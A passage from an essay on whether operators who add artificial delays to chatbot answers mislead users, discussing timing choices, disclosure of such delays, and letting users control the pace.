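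A common reply is that operators choose all display timing. They decide how many requests a server handles at once, how large each piece of text is and how quickly it appears, so there is no natural speed to compare an artificial delay with. This is largely true, and it means that an added delay is not necessarily dishonest. Very fast display can also mislead people. Visitors to compar:IA called replayed answers "superficial" more often than identical text that appeared gradually.

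Some choices of response timing can still be less honest than others. A photographer has to choose some angle, but can choose one that makes a small hotel room look large. Whether the operator chose the timing matters less than whether it leads people to believe something false about the answer, and whether the operator is counting on that.

### Disclosure

If an operator tells users that a delay is artificial, and they understand, the delay no longer deceives them. A delay that gives people time to think should keep its effect, but one that only makes the system seem hardworking should lose most of it, because users know that the system did no extra work.

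The first kind of delay also doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones, because it is the same for both. If it raises acceptance at all, it should raise it for right and wrong answers alike. Disclosing the delay would therefore take nothing of value away from users.

Disclosing an artificial delay may not remove the objection to it or its effect on trust. A sentence in the terms of service protects the company, but most users will never read it and will still believe that the model is thinking. Even people who have read it may feel that a slow answer is more considered, just as people who knew about the illusory truth effect could not fully avoid it. They would no longer be deceived about the delay, but it could still influence their judgment in a way they would reject. No one has tested how people judge answers after learning that a delay is artificial.

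Tan and colleagues also suggest letting users control the pace. Someone who has chosen a 30-second pause knows why it is there and can switch it off when a question is urgent.
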